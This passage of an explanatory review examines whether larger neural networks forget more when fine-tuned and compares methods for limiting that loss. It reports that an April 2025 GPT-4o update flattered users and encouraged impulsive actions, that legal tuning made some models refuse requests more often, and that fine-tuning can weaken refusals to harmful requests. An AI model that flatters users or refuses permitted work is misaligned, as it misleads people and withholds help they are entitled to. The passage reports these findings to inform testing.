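*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia et al., 2025) offers an explanation for these mixed results. A network's hidden layers turn an image into features, such as edges or textures, and its output layer combines them into an answer. Suppose a network can tell cats from dogs and now has to tell ships from trucks. It can learn this in two ways.

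In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the features stay almost the same, and the network learns by using them slightly differently. In the feature-learning regime, the network reshapes the features to suit ships and trucks. The part of the output layer that separates cats from dogs then receives altered features, so it becomes less accurate.

How much the features change depends on the network's width, N, and on a scaling factor, γ, that the researchers choose:

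change in features ∝ γ / √N

In the first setup that Graldi and colleagues tested, γ is 1, so a network four times as wide changes its features half as much. In the second, γ equals γ₀ × √N and the learning rate also rises with width. The width then cancels out, so how much the features change depends only on γ₀.

Wider ResNets forgot less in the first setup, but width made no difference in the second, where γ₀ was set to 1. Graldi and colleagues conclude that width reduces forgetting only when it makes the network lazier.

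When γ₀ was below about 0.1, the networks forgot little, and wider ones forgot less. Above that, forgetting rose sharply and greater width no longer reduced it. In a two-layer network trained on only 30 images, forgetting even grew with width when γ₀ was high. Final accuracy peaked at a γ₀ of about 0.1 for every width. Lazier networks, which have a lower γ₀, were less accurate because they learned less.

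The same account explains the effect of training time. When Graldi and colleagues trained networks for longer, the features changed more, forgetting increased and the advantage of width shrank. The account may also explain the effect of depth, because adding layers normally makes the features change more. With a correction that cancels this effect, depth made no difference to forgetting.

Pretraining can make a network lazy in a different way. Graldi and colleagues trained networks on five tasks with either 2 or 40 image classes each. With 40 classes, the networks learned such broadly useful features from the first task that they hardly changed them later, and wider networks forgot less. With 2 classes, width did not reduce forgetting. The first 40-class task thus acted like a short pretraining, which fits Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained networks forgot less.

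By this reasoning, larger language models should also forget less, since they start with useful features. But Graldi and colleagues trained their networks with plain gradient descent, whereas Luo and colleagues used Adam. With Adam, a wider model is not necessarily lazier at the same learning rate. The difference in optimizer could help explain the conflicting results, but none of these studies tests whether it does.

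### How the experiments differ

The table compares the two main image studies with the two main language studies that found larger losses in larger models.

| | Ramasesh and colleagues | Mirzadeh and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Previous task | Earlier tasks | General ability | General ability and earlier tasks |
| New tasks | Two halves of one image set | Rotated digits, or groups of photo classes | Five writing tasks | Eight tasks in several languages and formats |
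| Output layer | Usually one per task | Shared for digits, one per task for photos | Shared | Shared |
| Learning rate | Several tried for each size | Chosen for each network | One for all sizes | One for both sizes |
| Passes per task | About 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 or 5 |

The choice of test affects how much forgetting researchers find. Ramasesh and colleagues also checked how well their networks still recognised the pretraining images after learning either the photo classes or house-number digits. This is the closest equivalent, for image classifiers, to a test of general ability. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

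| Network | Before | After photos | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 5.7 million | 27.17 | 18.59 | 0.85 |
| Transformer, 19.6 million | 36.99 | 32.22 | 7.76 |
| Transformer, 86.7 million | 47.65 | 43.00 | 30.22 |
| ResNet, 14.0 million | 37.87 | 12.33 | 0.01 |
| ResNet, 62.6 million | 44.59 | 20.80 | 0.27 |

Measuring general ability reveals much more forgetting but does not reverse the effect of size. The largest transformer, which barely forgot its previous task in the main experiment, lost 17.43 points of general ability after learning house numbers. Larger transformers still lost a smaller share of their starting accuracy, with losses of 97% for the smallest and 37% for the largest.

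The ResNets trained on house numbers are an exception if forgetting is measured in points lost. The largest lost more than the smallest (44.3 points versus 37.9), but only because it started higher and both ended near zero. Something similar happened to the BLOOMZ models on MMLU.

Some of these losses may come from a mismatch between the altered features and the original output layer. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) avoids this problem by training a new classifier on the fine-tuned network's features. In all four model families it tested, the larger ones still lost less of their broad ability.

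On TRACE, by contrast, the direction of the trend did depend on the test. The larger chat models lost more general ability but forgot slightly less of the new tasks. This difference in what researchers measure explains part of the conflict, but not why size affects general ability differently in these language and image experiments.

The effect of pretraining data may also depend on the test. Ramasesh and colleagues found that networks pretrained on more images forgot less of their previous task. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) tested accuracy across several image sets and found that a network pretrained on 100 million images deteriorated much less than similar ones pretrained on 400 million.

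Task similarity also affects forgetting in image networks. Graldi and colleagues varied it by scrambling a smaller or larger part of each digit image, with a different scramble for each task. When the tasks were more alike, the features changed less and forgetting stayed low over a wider range of γ₀. Their comparison of 2 and 40 classes suggests that similarity also affects whether width helps, although tasks with more classes also contain more data.

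For language models, task similarity is only a plausible cause. Ramasesh and colleagues always drew both tasks in a pair from the same image set, while TRACE moves between Chinese posts, Python code and German news. However, Jiang and colleagues found that the larger Llama 2 model did worse than the smaller one on the writing sequence but not on the mixed one. If dissimilar tasks especially harmed larger models, one would expect the reverse.

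A separate output layer for each task makes remembering easier, because later training doesn't change the output layers for earlier tasks and the network is given the task's identity at test time. To check whether this explained their result, Ramasesh and colleagues used one shared output layer for two tasks, and larger networks still forgot less. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that width helped with both kinds of output layer.

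These checks rule out the separate layers as the sole cause of the image results, but they are easier than continual instruction tuning of a language model. In the shared-layer test by Ramasesh and colleagues, the answers stayed the same and only the images changed. For example, the network had to recognise dolphins and then whales as aquatic mammals. A language model has to switch between different kinds of answer and infer from the prompt which kind to give. No one has tested whether this requirement affects larger models more.

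Poor tuning is a plausible reason for the losses on TRACE, but the evidence is indirect. In experiments by Graldi and colleagues, changing how the output and learning rate scaled with width removed the benefit of width. Shenfeld and colleagues found no disadvantage for larger language models after searching over settings. Neither study ran the same comparison both with and without tuning each size separately.

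Training time is the explanation with the clearest experimental support in image networks, because Wenger and colleagues and Graldi and colleagues both varied it directly. However, their networks started from random weights. Ramasesh and colleagues found that training pretrained networks on the first task ten times longer than necessary did not increase forgetting, but they did not similarly extend training on the second task.

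It is less clear that training time explains the language results. Full fine-tuning on TRACE took roughly 1,000 updates for eight tasks, about as many as Ramasesh and colleagues used for two, although Luo and colleagues used a much longer sequence. In *Towards Continual Learning*, ordinary fine-tuning moved a language model steadily further from its original state over 45,000 training examples, whether these were all new or the same 9,000 repeated five times. Longer training may also increase forgetting in language models, but this experiment does not show that it harms larger ones more.

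### How much of the conflict is real?

Most of the conflict seems to come from differences in what researchers measured and how they trained the networks. For both image networks and language models, size helps in some experiments but not in others.

Size may still help image classifiers more than it helps language models. In the main image experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues, doubling a network's size roughly halved its average error on the two tasks. On six other image sets, doubling size reduced the error by 19% to 65%. This error reflects learning as well as forgetting, but the researchers note that their language models did not improve with size in the same way.

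Larger image networks balanced old and new abilities better, but Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in language models of every size they tested. The image study mainly tested the previous task, while Shenfeld and colleagues tested general ability. Their smallest language model was also about 35 times as large as the largest image network. The different results could therefore come from the type of model, the abilities tested, or the model sizes.

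The loss of general ability on TRACE is the hardest result to reconcile with the image studies, because the larger chat models fell behind the smaller ones on MMLU. In the tests by Ramasesh and colleagues, larger image networks always ended up performing better on the pretraining images than smaller ones of the same type, even when both had forgotten nearly everything.

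## What follows for models that are updated after release?

Developers and customers cannot tell from a model's size how much it will forget when they fine-tune it again. They have to test the model they intend to use, before and after the update. Several methods can reduce forgetting, but the evidence for them comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and each method has drawbacks.

### A small pilot can mislead

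Training a large model is expensive, so a developer may want to try an update on a smaller one first, but this can be misleading. On TRACE, full fine-tuning barely changed the MMLU score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but lowered the 13-billion model's score by 12.73 points, a loss that a pilot on the smaller model would not have revealed.

A pilot on a small model can also overstate how much a larger one will forget. After correcting for lucky guesses, Harmon and colleagues found that when Alibaba instruction-tuned its Qwen2.5-Coder models, the 3-billion-parameter model lost the answers to 13.0% of all questions and the 32-billion one lost the answers to 8.4%. Pilots at several sizes don't always solve the problem. After further pretraining on code, the loss grew with size from 3 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model lost the least. A developer who extended the trend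 from the smaller models would have expected it to lose more than the 14-billion one.

Remedies for forgetting can also work differently at different model sizes. On TRACE, replaying old data hardly improved the general ability of the 7-billion-parameter models but clearly helped the 13-billion-parameter ones. A developer who tested replay only on the smaller model might have abandoned the method.

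For a customer choosing between two model sizes, the scores after the update matter more than how far they fell. On TRACE, the larger chat models scored higher than the smaller ones on all six benchmarks after LoRA training, but lower on MMLU and BBH after full fine-tuning. It therefore makes sense to test both sizes with the planned training method.

### The same questions before and after

Before an update, the developer gives the released model a fixed set of questions and saves every answer. After the update, the developer gives the updated model the same questions, with the same prompts, settings and scoring program. The developer can then count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

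Suppose a company fine-tunes a support assistant on English product manuals. It tests the assistant on 1,000 four-option questions, 800 in English and 200 in Spanish, with these invented results:

| Questions | Right before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (800) | 650 | 30 | 80 | 700 |
| Spanish (200) | 150 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| All (1,000) | 800 | 90 | 90 | 800 |

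The model now gets 90 questions wrong that it used to get right, even though its average is still 80%. Two thirds of those questions are in Spanish, where its accuracy has fallen from 75% to 50% and its above-chance score has fallen by half, from 67% to 33%.

Some of these flips are due to chance. By the formula Harmon and colleagues use, about 8 of the 60 lost Spanish answers were originally lucky guesses. Other flips may come from randomness in how the model chooses its words. The developer can measure this randomness by running the released model twice and counting the flips between runs.

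The flips also help to show whether a change in the score could be chance. If the update made no real difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the net change would have a standard deviation of about:

√(answers lost + answers gained)

For the Spanish questions, the standard deviation is √70, or about 8, so the net loss of 50 is far too large to be chance. If the model had instead lost 12 Spanish answers and gained 8, the standard deviation would be about 4.5. A net loss of 4 could then easily be chance, and the company would need more questions.

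Real updates can follow the same pattern. Harmon and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after instruction tuning. Its overall above-chance score rose from 69.7% to 71.3%, but its score on two tests about sport and films fell from 76.4% to 63.7%. In the liberal arts, the score barely moved (78.6% to 78.9%), although the model lost the answers to 5.3% of the questions and gained the answers to 5.6%. The two versions received different prompts, which may explain some of the changed answers. A developer testing an update to a chat model can avoid this problem by giving both versions the same prompts.

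Reading a sample of the answers that became wrong after an update can reveal the cause. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained to reason about code put their answers inside Python programs. Others answered with a number from the list of options when the test required a letter. These failures matter if a customer's software needs a letter, but a clearer prompt may fix them. If the model retains knowledge that no longer appears in its answers, brief retraining may also help.

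### Which abilities to test

Thede and colleagues, most of them at the information company Thomson Reuters, studied the common case of a company adapting a chat model that another developer has released. They ran a test suite of about 19,300 questions and tasks three times on every version of each model. Their 80-billion-parameter model kept its knowledge score while its multilingual score fell by 16.4%, so a test of English knowledge alone would have missed the decline.

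Their suite also covers situations that exams leave out. After legal instruction tuning, scores for carrying out requests with missing details fell by 17.5% for the Llama models and 54.9% for the Gemma models, because the models refused more often. In some legal settings, a refusal may be better than a guess, so the developer has to decide whether this change is a fault. Scores for keeping track of a conversation over several turns also fell, by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma, and it is harder to see an advantage in that change.

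A safety check needs to test whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. If it tested only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The check is worth running even when the new data contain nothing unsafe, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

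### An update that passed its tests

Even a broad set of tests can miss a change that nobody thought to measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes what went wrong.

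Before the release, the company ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest or helpful answers. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users.

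By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. That night, the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In an early explanation, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

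This case involves only one model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of size. It also doesn't demonstrate forgetting. The company attributes the change to what it rewarded during training. It also says its post-training starts from a pretrained base model, so the new version may not have been trained from the old one.

The case shows why developers should test the combined update as well as its parts, and keep the old version ready to restore. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials looked good.

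### Mixing old or general data into the update

One simple remedy is to add general instructions to the new training data. Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 instructions from the Alpaca collection into their sequence of writing tasks. LLaMA-7B's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.72% to 26.8% without the general instructions, but only to 30% with them. After correction for chance, the model kept about half of its original score with the instructions and about a fifth without them.

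The team reports this experiment only for models of about 7 billion parameters, and only for one part of each test. LLaMA had received no instruction tuning before the sequence. A chat model has already learned from general instructions, so adding more might help it less.

Wang and colleagues tested replay at two model sizes, using 10% of the data from earlier tasks along with examples from LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen instructions and answers. The table shows the average change in general ability, in points, after full fine-tuning on TRACE.

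| Model | Without replay | With replay | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −2.58 | −2.31 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −13.32 | −9.30 | 4.02 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | −2.77 | −2.41 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | −9.27 | −5.52 | 3.75 |
| Baichuan2, 7 billion | −2.89 | −2.93 | −0.04 |

Replay removed between 30% and 40% of the average loss in the larger models, but at most 13% in the smaller ones. One reason is that most of the smaller models' losses were in grade-school mathematics, which replay did not restore, and all five models still scored below 9% there. The larger models had also lost a lot on MMLU, where replay saved 5.84 points for Llama 2 and 10.80 for Vicuna. Both still ended about 7 points below their original MMLU scores.

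Replay raised the average final score on the target tasks from 48.7% to 55.5% for the smaller Llama 2 model and from 49.9% to 56.6% for the larger one. But the developer must store some data from every earlier update. A customer can do this for its own updates but rarely has the data that went into the released model.

Adding written reasoning to the new training data preserved mathematical ability better than replay did. The answers in TRACE's two arithmetic tasks are numbers without working. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write out the reasoning for examples from all eight tasks, checked it against the correct answers, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 500 examples per task. The model then scored about 16% on grade-school mathematics, 12.7 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning but well below its original 26.08%.

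The model given ordinary fine-tuning seems to have trained on ten times as many examples, so lighter training may account for part of this benefit. The method also requires a stronger model to write the reasoning. It did not prevent forgetting on the target tasks, where backward transfer was −13 points, compared with −8.3 for ordinary fine-tuning on the full data.

A developer who still has the pretraining text can replay that instead. Bethune and colleagues found that this helps most when the new data differ greatly from the pretraining text, as mathematics problems do. Their scaling law implies that small models would benefit most in absolute terms, the reverse of the result on TRACE. But the law describes how well a model predicts its pretraining text, which may not match how well it performs on benchmarks.

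### Keeping the model's predictions stable

A customer without any of the original data can use the model to generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model only the marker that opens a text and let it continue. It produced passages like those in pretraining data, including the start of a medical study, an article about Cinderella and a Python program.

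They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for changing its predictions on such text:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × change in predictions on the generated text

The change in predictions is measured as the KL divergence between the original model and the model being trained, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives one next word a probability of 70% and another 30%. Ordinary replay trains the model on whichever word appears in the text, while the penalty discourages changes to either probability, which gives a less noisy signal.

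The new task was writing Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and the training set had about 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty prevented almost all of that loss. It worked equally well with generated text and with public pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3.

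Ordinary replay of the OLMo 3 data, without the penalty, caused more forgetting than using no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model then had to learn a second kind of unfamiliar text. A customer who replaces missing pretraining data with someone else's could therefore increase forgetting.

The penalty requires extra computation because the model has to process the replay text as well as the new data. It also can't prevent forgetting in a model with almost no spare capacity. The Verilog experiment is the team's only one on a model with at least 1 billion parameters, and it involved a single new task. None of its three tests covered refusals. Text that resembles pretraining data probably contains few refusals, so a developer would need to protect them separately.

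### Protecting refusals

Alssum and colleagues tested six continual-learning methods for this purpose. Most use 250 stored safety examples or limit how far the model can change. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after fine-tuning on harmless grade-school mathematics.

| Method | How it protects refusals | Attack success rate | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% |
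| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | 22.0% |
| DER | Penalises changed predictions on safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | Adjusts updates that would worsen performance on safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| LwF | Keeps internal states on the new data close to the original ones | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from safety training and the new task | 16.0% | 22.8% |
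| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |

Four of the methods prevented nearly all of the damage but lowered mathematics scores by 2.2 to 4.4 points. Alssum and colleagues judged dark experience replay (DER) the best overall. It uses a penalty similar to the one Marek and colleagues used, but applies it to stored safety requests.

DER also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded unsafe. When 10% of the new data were harmful, the refusal rate for these requests was 14.4% with DER, 3.0% with LwF (learning without forgetting) and 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF also needs no stored safety data. But when the harmful share rose to 20%, the attack success rate was 55.6% with LwF and 3.5% with DER. LwF may therefore suit a developer who trusts the new data, while DER is safer for a company that fine-tunes models on data uploaded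 by customers.

The stored examples came from the dataset the team had used for the original safety training. Someone who fine-tunes another company's chat model would have to write or find substitutes, which might work less well. The team tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the methods work as well in larger ones.

### Merging and limiting the update

Merging is attractive to customers because it needs no old data. In its simplest form, the developer averages the weights of the original and updated models:

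merged weights = α × original weights + (1 − α) × updated weights

A larger α keeps the model closer to the original. Thede and colleagues tested a more selective form of merging on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and also tried LoRA with different ranks. With both methods, the settings that preserved more of the models' earlier abilities also reduced their improvement on legal tasks.

Merging can also fail outright. When Harmon and colleagues merged the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model with OpenThinker3, a version trained on reasoning examples, the merged model often repeated words and never reached an answer. Merging with an earlier OpenThinker model brought small overall gains. A merged model therefore needs the same tests as any other update.

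General data are not a dependable remedy either. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal training mixture with general instructions from another collection, Tulu 3. The models then lost slightly more mathematical ability and became worse at refusing unsafe requests, but kept more of their ability to follow a required format. The general instructions that helped LLaMA on MMLU might therefore weaken a different ability in another model.

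Thede and colleagues suggest that developers will need methods aimed at particular abilities, because limiting the whole update also limits what the model learns. Developers can use the record of lost answers to decide where to start. In the invented example, the company could add Spanish questions and answers to its training data, leaving out the 200 in the test, then rerun the whole test.
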